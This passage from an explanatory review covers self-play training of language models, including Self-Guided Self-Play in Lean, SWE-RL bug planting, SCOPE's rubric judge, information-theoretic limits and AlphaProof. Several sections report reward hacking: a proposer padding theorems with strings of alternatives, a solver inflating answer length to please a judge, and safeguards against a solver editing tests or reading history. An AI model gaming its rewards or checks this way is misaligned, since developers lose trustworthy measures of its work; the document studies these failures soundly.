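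The proposer's reward is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 minus the solve rate, as in Absolute Zero, except that it is also zero for the easiest 30% of problems in each round. The second is the guide's score:

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5, complexity runs from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions. The score has a minimum of zero, and it is always zero if complexity is 3 or 4. Suppose the proposer writes a theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary assumptions, and the solver proves it in two of eight attempts. The guide's score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, the difficulty part is 0.75, and the reward is 4.5 before rescaling. If the same theorem were combined with a string of unrelated alternatives, the reward would be zero at any solve rate.

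The targets came from a large set of mathematics problems, from school to undergraduate level, that software had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues removed the easy ones and those that were clearly false, which left 3,323. In each round, the solver made eight attempts at each target and each new problem. A target counted as solved if any attempt in any round proved it.

### Removing one part at a time

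Bailey and colleagues reran the system without some of its parts, and each version failed in its own way.

Without the guide, the proposer learned to write artificially complex problems. More than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a theorem is moderately hard to prove because the solver has to untangle the clauses and find one that holds, but this difficulty has little to do with the mathematics of the target. The solver had far more solvable problems to train on than in the full system, but it solved fewer targets.

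When the proposer also couldn't see the targets, the results were no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The proposer still wrote plenty of problems of suitable difficulty, but they didn't help with the target theorems. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the difficulty reward isn't enough.

With **a frozen proposer**, the solver did better than with ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than in either version that trained the proposer on the targets. It mastered the kinds of problem the proposer tended to write, and each round produced fewer useful new ones. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, also uses a fixed proposer when it trains on variations of a single hard problem. This limitation may matter less in a short training run on one problem than in a long one.

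The last failure was **loss of variety in the solver**. Bailey and colleagues replaced their solver's update rule with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of its group. The solver's answers quickly became almost identical, so on most problems, its eight attempts all succeeded or all failed. The proposer got no reward for these solve rates of 0 or 1 and stopped learning, and the system did no better than CISPO alone. The rule that worked trains only on correct proofs, and only for problems that the solver gets right in at most half of its attempts, so it doesn't keep reinforcing answers that are already reliable.

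The narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured in single runs therefore does more damage in a loop, because it also removes the signal the proposer uses to decide what to write next.

### What the main results amount to

The full system overtook ordinary reinforcement learning and, in fewer than 80 rounds, passed the highest level that the fitted curve predicted ordinary reinforcement learning would reach. After 6.3 million generated proofs, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four attempts at each.

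The comparison with the larger model is less impressive than it sounds. The large model made four attempts at each of 3,323 theorems, or about 13,000 proofs, and the small model generated about 470 times as many. Even if each of the large model's proofs took 96 times as much computing, in proportion to its size, the small model would have used about five times as much on generation alone. By round 200 the solver had attempted each target about 1,600 times, and a single success was enough. The experiment doesn't show how many targets the large model would have solved with 1,600 attempts. Bailey and colleagues call the large model a yardstick, which is fair, but the result doesn't show that self-play made the small model better overall.

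The comparison with methods that used the same starting model is more useful. Self-Guided Self-Play solved more targets than ordinary reinforcement learning or sampling from the unchanged model. After about a million proofs, it also overtook STP, an earlier self-play method built for Lean. The share of targets that the solver proved within eight attempts rose steadily, so the gains didn't come only from making more attempts.

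To compare runs beyond the point where they stopped, Bailey and colleagues fitted each one with the curve

R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R_C is the share of targets solved after C generations, R_0 is the starting share, C_mid marks the middle of the curve, B sets how fast it rises, and A is the level it approaches with unlimited computing. The fitted A was 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning. It was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. Refitting the main run on half of its data points changed A by about 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point gap is weak evidence that the guide raises the final level. The refits also don't measure how much a second training run would differ. The full system's lead at every point in the run is better evidence for the guide.

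A curve of this shape always levels off, so the fit can't show whether progress would ever stop. But if the curve is right, about 1,100 of the 3,323 targets would remain unsolved however long the system ran. Some of those may be impossible to prove, because Bailey and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to remove targets it classified as unprovable but kept the uncertain cases.

Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of the targets in 4 million generations. The system with stepping-stone problems had solved almost 10% of these after 8 million. This does expand what the system can solve, but the comparison slightly overstates the gain, because a second run of ordinary reinforcement learning would probably solve a few of those targets by luck, as with the problems in MATH-Beyond. In another analysis, the solver trained on more of a target's stepping-stone problems as it got closer to solving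 that target. This could mean that the stepping stones help, or only that the solver was getting better at that kind of mathematics.

The starting model had already learned Lean through large-scale reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that self-play can take a freshly pretrained model this far. In a way this strengthens the result, since the network could evidently still learn more after that training.

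People also did part of the guide's work. Bailey and colleagues ran a long test, read the proposer's problems, noted their faults and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise them. The rule about strings of alternatives targets the same fault that appears without the guide. A proposer in another field would probably find a different shortcut, and someone would have to notice it.

Outside models helped too. The guide at first gave its scores in the right format only 55% of the time, so Bailey and colleagues trained it on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini. The examples were meant to teach the format, but they contained scores, so they may have passed on some judgement as well. Two other provers filtered out easy targets, and one of them also found false statements by proving their negations. None of this help continued during the run, and it was much less than having a person choose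 every task, as in the experiments with partial credit. Still, the list of targets, the definition of a good stepping stone and the tests for a usable problem all came from outside the loop.

### Learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues try to explain all these plateaus with one idea. A loop with no outside input can't add information, just as training on the model's own scores can't. They argue that the loop can still make unusable information usable to the model, and that progress stops when the new problems contain less and less that the model can learn.

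They make this precise with the minimum description length principle. Take some data X and a model with a limited size and limited time to think. Among all the programs P that such a model could run, find the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is how badly the program predicts the data. The length of the best program measures the patterns the model can learn, which Liu, Qi and colleagues call learnable information. The remaining prediction error is whatever still looks random to that model. A model can learn little from a thousand zeros or a thousand coin flips, because both need only a very short program, though the zeros leave no error and the coin flips leave a thousand bits. Useful training problems lie between these two extremes, and their position depends on the model, since a pattern that is obvious to a large model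 may look like noise to a small one.

The definition also explains how a model can set itself problems it can't solve. Multiplying 7,919 by 104,729 is easy, but finding those two primes from their product, 829,348,951, is much harder. A proposer can multiply the numbers and ask for the factors without knowing how to factor. Abduction problems in Absolute Zero work the same way. But if solving a problem is too much harder than posing it, the solver never succeeds, and the answers are effectively random to a solver of that size.

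Liu, Qi and colleagues estimate the learnable information in a set of problems by measuring how much better a model predicts each token after training on the set than when it first saw the token. If the model gave a token a probability of 1/16 at first and 1/2 after training, it gained three bits on that token. They found that induction problems contained much more learnable information than Absolute Zero's other two kinds of problem. Over several rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated wildly instead of growing, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became more alike.

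They propose three remedies:

- **Feed the solver's progress back.** The proposer and verifier should improve along with the solver, for example by having the improved solver's best answers turned into new questions.
- **Let the model grow.** Later rounds should use more parameters, or allow longer reasoning, because a model of fixed size eventually can't absorb richer problems.
- **Look for outside information.** The proposer should use the solver's failures to decide which documents to search for, and then write problems that depend on them.

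Their experiments test the diagnosis on a small scale but don't include a system with all three remedies. They also admit that the measure is new and that learnable information may not help with any particular task. A model can learn a great deal about strings of alternatives, for example, without getting better at geometry. Self-Guided Self-Play shows that this problem is serious. Without its guide, the proposer supplied more problems that the solver could learn from, but the solver did worse on the targets.

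*CompassPlay* (2026) deals with this by rewarding the proposer for problems that should improve the solver on a chosen set of reference problems. Training on a problem moves the weights a small step along its gradient g. If g_ref is the gradient for the reference set, a step of size η reduces the loss on that set by roughly η · g · g_ref, so a problem is useful when the two gradients point the same way. The calculation needs no extra training of the solver. With a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the method beat Absolute Zero's difficulty reward by 1.5 points on programming and 2.7 on mathematics. These gains are small, and someone has to choose the reference problems.

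### Do any of the newer systems avoid a plateau?

*SPADE* comes closest. Its proposer writes a game and a hint that explains the main idea without giving the answer. It is rewarded for the difference between the solver's average score with the hint and without it. In one game the solver scored 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a difference of 0.35. If the solver always wins, or fails even with the hint, the difference is zero. The reward also includes a bonus for games that the solver wins about half the time. The proposer sees earlier games that had a large difference, so it can write variations of them.

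Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 400 steps and tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. They then removed parts of the system and recorded the best average each version reached.

| Version | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| Full system | 58.3 |
| Without outside documents | 53.5 |
| Without memory of earlier games | 53.2 |
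| Fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Proposer not trained, and no memory | 40.5 |

The versions without documents or memory peaked around step 111 and then declined, sometimes to below the untrained model's performance. The version with a fixed set of games peaked around step 175, while the full system held its gains until late in the run. This fits what Bailey and colleagues found with a frozen proposer. The fixed games came from a much stronger model, so their quality alone wasn't enough to sustain progress.

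It also fits two of the three remedies, since the full system trains its proposer and brings in outside text, though it samples that text at random, regardless of the solver's failures. The evidence on model size is indirect because nobody made a model larger during a run. The average gain was 5.2 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, 5.7 for an 8-billion one and 8.1 for the 30-billion one.

The model held its gains for 400 steps, but this doesn't show that it kept improving. Its largest gains, 6 to 18 points, were on puzzles that resemble the games it practised on, and it gained only about one point on the AIME competition problems. Even at the end, only about a third of the games had a solver win rate between 20% and 80%. Liu, Yu and colleagues also expect the model's size to limit the games, since it can't write an environment more complicated than it can express.

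The other recent results come from shorter runs or address different questions. In Explorer-Zero, 200 steps of self-play followed by training on human-written tasks beat training on human-written tasks alone in all three environments, although some of the gain may come from the extra practice. In Lean, *CompassPlay* used 40% less computing time to match what the difficulty reward achieved in 150 rounds. This shows that better problems speed up learning, but not that they raise the final level.

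Yu, Mou and colleagues report a plateau in a simpler loop, where a model trains repeatedly on answers it has labelled itself. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 on mathematics benchmarks in three rounds, then gained little or got worse. They attribute this to labelling mistakes that accumulate from round to round. Absolute Zero and Self-Guided Self-Play avoid this failure by checking answers with Python and Lean, but it could affect R-Zero and any other system that relies on the model's own judgment to verify answers.

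So far, no published run shows a model that keeps improving for as long as it trains on its own problems. Most known causes of the plateau have partial fixes, and with them, runs that used to peak after about a hundred steps now last several hundred. The longest-lasting runs all depend on outside input, either a list of targets or a supply of human documents.

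## Where new information enters the training loop

Information theory partly explains why the longest-lasting self-play runs needed outside input. A model that trains only on its own output cannot learn a fact about the world that its weights don't already hold. It can still improve, because many improvements require no new facts.

### The data-processing inequality

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a stranger is equally likely to have been born on any of the 36,525 days of a century, finding the exact date takes log₂ 36,525, or about 15.2 bits. A document that gives only the month and year supplies about 10.2 of those bits.

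Now suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, as a copy of a copy depends on the original letter only through the first copy. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

However carefully someone retouches the second copy, it can't contain more about the letter than the first copy did.

In a closed training loop, a model trains on problems and answers that it wrote, with no outside input, so its weights can't end up with more information about the world than the base model's weights held. Sampling adds randomness, but random numbers contain no information about the world. If the base model's weights hold nothing about a stranger's date of birth, a thousand rounds of training on its own questions about birthdays won't change that, although the model may become very confident about some date. This fits the nearly unchanged SimpleQA scores that Wu and colleagues measured,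 since verdicts on reasoning problems contain no information about the facts that SimpleQA tests.

### Facts and consequences

The inequality allows for AlphaZero's success, although a careless application would rule it out because AlphaZero started from random weights and studied no human games. The program that simulated the board contained the rules of Go, which in principle determine the best move in every position. Someone who knew the rules and had unlimited computing power would therefore have no uncertainty about perfect play. Self-play only had to work out some of what the rules implied.

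Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, distinguish the information in some data from the information that a reader with limited time can get out of it. In their example, a list contains a single 1 among zeros, and the task is to find its position. A full list of 1,024 entries supplies 10 bits. A reader with time to look at only 256 entries gains 2.8 bits on average, and one with time for 512 gains 5.5. The reader gets more information by doing more work, even though the list never changes and the inequality holds throughout.

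A language model is in a similar position with mathematics and algorithms, where it mostly has to derive consequences of information it already has. The inequality does limit what a model can learn about facts it cannot work out by reasoning, such as the function names in a company's private software or this morning's prices.

Some facts follow from known ones but take too much computing to work out, so for practical purposes they are missing. For example, the melting point of a new compound follows from textbook physics, but if the calculation is too large for any computer, someone has to melt a sample to find it.

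### How much information a verdict carries

If a share p of attempts pass, one pass/fail verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when half the attempts pass. When 1% pass, it is about 0.08 bits, because a failure is what anyone would have predicted. A success at that rate carries 6.6 bits and a failure only 0.014.

| Share of attempts that pass | Bits per verdict | Average attempts to the first success | Average bits gathered by then |
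|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 10,000 | 14.7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 1,000,000 | 21.4 |

A rarer success carries more information, but the number of attempts needed to get one grows far faster than that information. Partial credit can provide more information per attempt. If a program's reward is the number of tests it passes out of 20, the score can carry up to 4.4 bits.

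Reading supplies information much faster than pass/fail verdicts do. Suppose a model gives each token of an unfamiliar document a probability of 1/8. Each token then carries three bits, and a 500-token page carries 1,500 bits, about as many as 18,600 verdicts at a 1% pass rate. Much of that information concerns the writer's choice of words rather than facts, so the comparison overstates reading's advantage, but the gap is large enough to remain after allowing for this.

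These figures measure how surprising a verdict is to the model, not whether it contains anything new about the world. A proof checker's verdict follows entirely from the rules of logic and the submitted proof, so it saves the model some computing but supplies no outside facts. A verdict that depends on the world can supply them. If a registry office answered yes or no to guesses about the stranger's birthday, the model could find the date by trying up to 36,524 of them. If the office answered "earlier" or "later" instead, 16 questions would be enough. So a model that asks better questions can learn the same fact from far fewer checks.

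### Why copying is not improvement

Without any check, training on one's own output has no direction. Zenil and colleagues show this with the ordinary loss for training on examples. Let Q be a model's distribution over answers, and let R be the distribution of a successor that learns from samples of Q. The successor's expected loss is

E_Q[−log R(y)] = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

where H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's answers, which the successor can't change. The other term, the KL divergence, is zero only when R equals Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. If the old model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, so does the new one.

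In practice each generation learns from a limited sample, so the distribution also changes by chance. Zenil and colleagues measure variety as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.48 for a 40/60 split. Replacing the distribution with the frequencies in N samples multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/N. With ten samples per round, the expected variety falls to about 0.17 after ten rounds. Eventually only one answer remains, and since nothing favours the right answer, it is the wrong one 60% of the time. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are more complicated.

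A verifier changes which answers the successor learns to copy. If training keeps only answers that pass a sound check, a successor that copies them perfectly is always right. If training instead keeps answers that match the model's own majority vote, as in R-Zero, the perfect copy in this example is always wrong, because the majority answer is wrong. Both filters move the successor away from the starting model, but only the sound check moves it toward correct answers.

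Grounding is information or correction from outside the model, and it can remain useful even as its share of the training data shrinks. In a simple calculation by Zenil and colleagues, each round mixes the current distribution with a fixed, correct one, which gets a weight α. The share of the original error that remains is the product of (1 − α) over all rounds so far. If α runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the error remains after 99 rounds, although outside data makes up just 1% of the latest mixture. If α runs 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the remaining error levels off at about half. In this calculation, the error approaches zero only if the sum of the weights grows without limit, as it does in the first sequence but not the second.

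Zenil and colleagues also ran a small experiment without a language model. In each of 48 trials, they hid one of 11,250 rules that generate strings of bits, revealed eight bits, and had a program search for the rule over 14 rounds. When the program added its own predictions to the evidence, it predicted later bits with 54% accuracy and found one of the 48 rules. When each round revealed a true bit at a random position, it found 42. When the program selected the bit to reveal, choosing the one with the least certain prediction, it found all 48.

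Singling out one of 11,250 rules takes about 13.5 bits of information, which nearly determines the outcome. The more useful finding is that the program's chosen rule agreed perfectly with the accepted evidence in all three versions, so checking its consistency alone could not have distinguished the failing loop from the successful ones.

Zenil and colleagues accept that several outside checks are enough for a system to improve: the rules and result of a game, a sound proof checker, the measured speed of a program on a trusted benchmark, and measurements from experiments. In these cases, almost all the training text could be synthetic. They consider open-ended research harder, because a system must decide what to measure and may have to improve its own tests. Those tests must still be checked against something the system can't rewrite in its own favour.

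They also argue that open-ended self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", which means constructing explicit mechanisms, such as programs, equations or causal models, then deriving their consequences and testing them. Their paper's full title includes the claim that a technological singularity is not near without it. The requirement is weaker than it sounds, because they count any neural network that performs these steps, and they name Fable and Astra as advanced AI systems that already incorporate some of them. Their argument is strong against training a model on its own unfiltered output, but much weaker against the verified training loops that developers use.

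### Planting bugs in real software

Programming can offer both automatic checks and a large supply of outside information. Wei, Sun and colleagues, mostly at Meta, had a model create and repair bugs in real code repositories (*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, ICML, 2026). Each repository came with the software it needs to run, but the model received no bug reports, test commands or information about which tests existed.

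One model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer explores the repository, finds out how to run the tests, plants a bug, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. The solver then receives the broken code and the change that would restore those tests, and has to make them pass. For example, the proposer might delete a calendar program's leap-year code and the test for 29 February. The solver would be given the missing test and have to write the leap-year code again.

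A program checks each bug before the solver sees it:

- The test script must run on the original code, and enough tests must pass.
- The bug must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of passing tests fail.
- Weakening the tests must hide some of those failures.
- Restoring any one changed file must make at least one failing test pass, which shows that the change to that file is part of the bug.

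The last check stops the proposer from padding a small bug with irrelevant edits. To prevent cheating by the solver, the program also deletes the repository's version history, which could reveal the original code. It restores the original test files before judging a repair so that the solver cannot pass by editing them.

Wei and colleagues adapted the proposer's reward from Absolute Zero. The proposer receives −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs. For any other bug, the reward is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of the solver's repair attempts that succeed. The reward is 0.775 if one attempt in eight succeeds, 0.1 if half succeed, and −0.575 if seven in eight succeed.

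Even with this reward, a proposer simply asked for bugs settled on superficial one-line changes. Wei and colleagues got better training material by asking it to remove substantial pieces of code or undo changes from the version history. The system also turns the solver's failed repairs into new bugs, which look more like programmers' mistakes than missing blocks of code do.

The self-play training started from Meta's Code World Model as it was before its reinforcement learning stage. Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks in which a model fixes real software issues. Throughout training, the self-play model stayed ahead of a baseline trained on the same repositories with the same settings, but using issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. It also did better than a model that only practised repairing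 bugs from earlier rounds. The benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so the gains don't come from practising the test format.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on software doesn't need human bug reports. The training still depends on human work, because people wrote the repositories, including the tests and history that the proposer draws on. Some of this code may have been in the pretraining text, in which case part of the gain would come from practice rather than new information.

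Wei and colleagues argue that self-play without outside data cannot go beyond the rules of its environment and the model's existing knowledge. They imagine a person who, like the model in Absolute Zero, learns only from a Python interpreter. That person could master every detail of Python but would miss the far greater knowledge in real software. Wei and colleagues are right about facts and conventions, because no experiment with the interpreter would reveal how a particular web library names its functions. Their claim is less convincing about algorithms, because a person with enough time could work out a good sorting method from what the interpreter can do. In this respect, Absolute Zero is closer to AlphaZero than the thought experiment suggests.

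### Documents as a source of tasks

SPICE, a 2025 system, uses a collection of documents instead of repositories. According to Wei and colleagues, it improved general reasoning more than self-play methods that use no outside material. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) compare self-play systems in *SCOPE* and report that SPICE doesn't need human-written questions, but that its verifier has to match a short answer by fixed rules.

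Documents cover far more subjects than code repositories do, and their facts can reach the model through the reward, as the birthdays do in the registry example. But this reward is less reliable, because running a program shows how it behaves, while matching an answer to a document shows only that the two agree. If the document is wrong, a correct answer can be marked wrong. Short answers also leave out most of what people want from a document, such as an explanation, a summary or a plan.

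SCOPE (Kwan and colleagues, May 2026) tries to train on such open-ended tasks. The proposer starts from a Wikipedia article and writes a task, which may ask for a long answer, a summary, a plan or a piece of writing. A judge uses the article to write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The solver doesn't see the article or the rubric, but it can search for documents before answering. The judge gives each criterion a pass or fail, and the solver's main reward is the share that pass. For a task about why a town moved its market, a criterion might require the answer to mention a flood in 1953, which the solver would have to find.

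Kwan and colleagues explain this design with the learnable-information argument of Liu, Qi and colleagues. The task q must depend on the article d, so I(q;d) > 0, and the rubric G must contain information from the article that the task doesn't reveal, so I(G;d|q) > 0. Otherwise the solver could satisfy the rubric from its existing knowledge, without learning anything from the article.

Researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared each with a version trained on about 9,000 curated prompts, whose rubrics came partly from stronger models. GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers on eight open-ended benchmarks.

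| Model | Before training | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

SCOPE roughly matched the curated prompts. It also raised scores on short factual questions by 7.8 to 13.8 points, but the models could search while answering, so the gain doesn't show they memorised more facts. Kwan and colleagues combined the search of an early Qwen3 solver with the answer-writing of a later one, and vice versa. The later solver's searches helped most on questions that require several linked facts, and its answer-writing helped most on simpler ones. Training improved the model's ability to find and use outside information, which gets around the limit on facts stored in the weights but doesn't remove it.

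### When a model judges the answers

SCOPE's judge is a frozen copy of the base model, so its standards can't drift as the solver improves, but the solver can still learn to exploit them. Kwan and colleagues tested this by removing the system's two protections from the Qwen3 run, one at a time.

The judge tended to give longer answers higher scores, so SCOPE reduces the reward for answers above a certain length. Without that penalty, the solver wrote longer and longer answers and shortened its reasoning to make room for them. Its benchmark average ended at 32.8, below the untrained model's 37.7. SCOPE also rejects tasks that are unrelated to the source article or that don't identify their subject clearly. Without these checks, the proposer increasingly wrote generic tasks that earned a moderate score from the solver, and the benchmark average ended at 37.4.

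Both weakened versions kept up with the full system for two rounds and fell behind in the third. Each round had only 20 training steps per role, so the full system's three successful rounds don't rule out some other way of fooling the judge that takes longer to appear.

The quality of the rubrics mattered more than the size of the model that applied them. Changing the grader from 4 to 32 billion parameters moved the average by at most 0.7 points. Replacing the normal 8-billion-parameter rubric writer with a 4-billion one lowered the average by 2.8 points, because the smaller model often left out details specific to the article, so any answer on the right topic could pass. A 32-billion-parameter rubric writer raised the average by only 0.5 points. These results suggest that a modest judge is good enough when a document supplies the criteria, but they provide little evidence about judging work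 that goes beyond any available document.

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, studied a loop in which the judge changes too, because one model does the work, judges it and decides how to organise it. They trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The tasks were research projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy, such as building a trading strategy and testing it on past share prices.

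The model first improves its way of working while its weights stay fixed. It writes a plan that divides a project among several copies of itself and specifies each copy's role, what it must report back and the order of work. The copies carry out the plan, and the model compares the result with the previous best, keeps the better plan and writes a revision. It then carries out its best plan for each project 18 times, ranks the results through pairwise comparisons and trains on the 15 best runs. The plan is removed from the prompt during training so that the model learns to organise the work without it. The improved model then repeats the cycle.

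GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the trained model's work with the base model's on three projects outside the training set. The trained model won 53.9% of the comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two. Results on public benchmarks were more mixed. The score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 on MLR-Bench, a test of machine learning research, but only from 0.473 to 0.482 on DSBench, a data-science test, a change within the noise. Lee and colleagues report that the score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on four research benchmarks, so much of the gain on some of them must come from shorter outputs.

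Lee and colleagues also checked how often the model's judgments matched those of two outside language models. Agreement rose from 73% before training to 91% after one cycle and 93% after two, although the training examples contained only project work, not judging. This is encouraging, since agreement should have fallen if the model had begun to overrate its own work. But both outside models can be wrong, and one of them, GPT-5.5, had also written the projects. Two cycles are also too few to show what happens once the work becomes too difficult for the outside models to assess.

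The improvement doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality. Copies of one model hold no facts the model lacks, but dividing up the work can bring out more of what it holds. The copies also write and run programs, which makes some of their errors visible without a judge. In a separate comparison, the outside models rated work by several copies above work by a single copy 85% of the time. The several copies wrote about 2.4 times as much text on average, but their work still rated higher in 80% of comparisons between texts of similar length.

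Using different models could bring in more information, because each may have facts or habits that the others lack. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train several models together without labelled answers in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, and Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) train on debates between models in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. Both teams describe improvement without outside supervision as an unsolved problem.

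Different models may also share mistakes. Zenil and colleagues had 26 language models predict sequences of digits and measured how the predictions departed from any mixture of a large set of simple rules. These departures correlated at 0.47 between models from the same pretraining family and 0.29 between models from different families. The test was exploratory and used an artificial task, and part of the correlation may come from the method of measurement. If the pattern holds more widely, a judge from the solver's own family is especially likely to miss the solver's errors, and using a judge from another family would only partly fix this.

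### What a check requires in different fields

The computing needed to check an answer varies enormously. Lee and colleagues mention a study of the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, that may require more than 120 million CPU-hours. That would take a computer with 10,000 processor cores about 500 days. The same amount of computing could run a one-second software test 432 billion times. Learning from 1,600 attempts per problem, as in the earlier examples, would be practical for the software but not for the plasma.

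Proofs and programs can be checked reliably with little computing, but the checks mainly show what follows from known rules. An experiment reveals something new about the world but takes far longer, so the choice of experiment matters much more. A language model can also judge a strategy or an essay in seconds, but its judgment adds no facts unless it has documents or results that the model being trained lacks.

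| Field | What checks an answer | Where new facts come from | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A proof checker with fixed rules, though people or models may state the wrong theorem | The axioms are enough for the proof itself | Usually a little computing |
| Code | Tests, which can miss faults | Repositories, documentation and the behaviour of real systems | Little computing for a short program, more for a large project |
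| Laboratory science | Measurements, or simulations where the physics is well understood | The experiments | Materials, equipment and staff time, or up to millions of CPU-hours for a simulation |
| Strategy | The eventual outcome, or a judge's opinion beforehand | The actions of competitors, customers and others | Months or years for an outcome that nobody can rerun, seconds for a model's opinion |
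| Writing | Readers, or a model with a rubric | Documents and readers' reactions | A reader's time, or a little computing for a model's score |

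## Search, and training on what it finds

AlphaZero's tree search found better moves than its network suggested, and training then taught the network to suggest them. The same central step can be used to train language models on proofs and programs, because these take little computing to check. Researchers use a lot of computing to search for an answer that the model rarely gives, check it, train the model on it, and then search again with the stronger model.

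Ordinary reinforcement learning already does a weak form of this when it samples eight answers and reinforces the one that passes. A full search uses computation more selectively. In the earlier five-step example, a model that gets each step right one time in ten solves the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts. If a program could recognise each right step as soon as the model wrote it, the model would need an average of ten tries per step, or about 50 in all. But a proof checker can only confirm that a step is legal, and a legal step may not help complete the proof. The search must therefore also estimate how promising each unfinished proof is, as AlphaZero estimates who is winning, and it saves less computation when those estimates are poor.

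### When the cost of search falls

Suppose problems come in levels. The starting model solves a level-1 problem once in 100 attempts, a level-2 problem once in 10,000 and a level-3 problem once in a million. In each round, the system searches for solutions at the next level and trains on the ones that pass the check. If each round makes success on all the harder levels 50 times as likely, a level-3 problem takes a million attempts on average at the start, 20,000 after one round and 400 after two.

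The loop compounds only if the gain from each round keeps up with the rise in difficulty. If each round multiplies the chance of success on harder levels by g, the problems that the system first tackles in round n take 100 · (100/g)^(n−1) attempts each.

| Gain per round (g) | Attempts in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (search without training) | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 billion |
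| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 | about 6 |

At a gain of 200, each new level takes fewer attempts than the last. At a gain of 50, the number of attempts needed doubles each round, so a system limited to 10,000 attempts per problem stops after seven rounds. The base model would have needed 100 trillion attempts to solve a level-7 problem, so even a loop that eventually stops can go far beyond the base model's effective support.

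The gain depends on how much the solutions at one level help with the next, and this amount varied widely in the experiments on partial credit and easier tasks. The gain would probably shrink over time, as the network reaches its capacity or suitable problems run out.

Heavy search also makes a faulty verifier more dangerous. If one attempt in a thousand is wrong but passes the verifier, and one in a million is right, about 999 of every 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, and training reinforces them. This is one reason the clearest example of searching and then training on the results uses the Lean proof checker.

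### AlphaProof

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the theorem prover AlphaProof in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is what remains to be proved, and a move is a "tactic", a short instruction in Lean such as one that splits a claim into two cases. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.

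The search resembles AlphaZero's, with changes to suit proofs. There is no fixed list of legal tactics, so the program samples some from the network, discards those that Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same position. It samples more at positions that it visits often. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, all of them must be proved, so the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest. Because there is no opponent, the program never has to commit to a move and keeps a single tree for the whole attempt.

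AlphaZero starts every game from the same position, but a prover needs many different theorems to train on. People had written few in Lean, so the team trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate ordinary mathematics problems. It turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with several translations of each. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, a single translation was right 60% of the time. Wrong translations did little harm in training, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove them.

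AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then from 300,000 steps in human proofs from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Reinforcement learning then took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's specialised chips running for a day), and translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU-days. Each failure on a problem raised the search budget for the next attempt, up to a cap. AlphaProof learned only from those of its own attempts that ended in a proof or disproof, and a tenth of each training batch still came from Mathlib.

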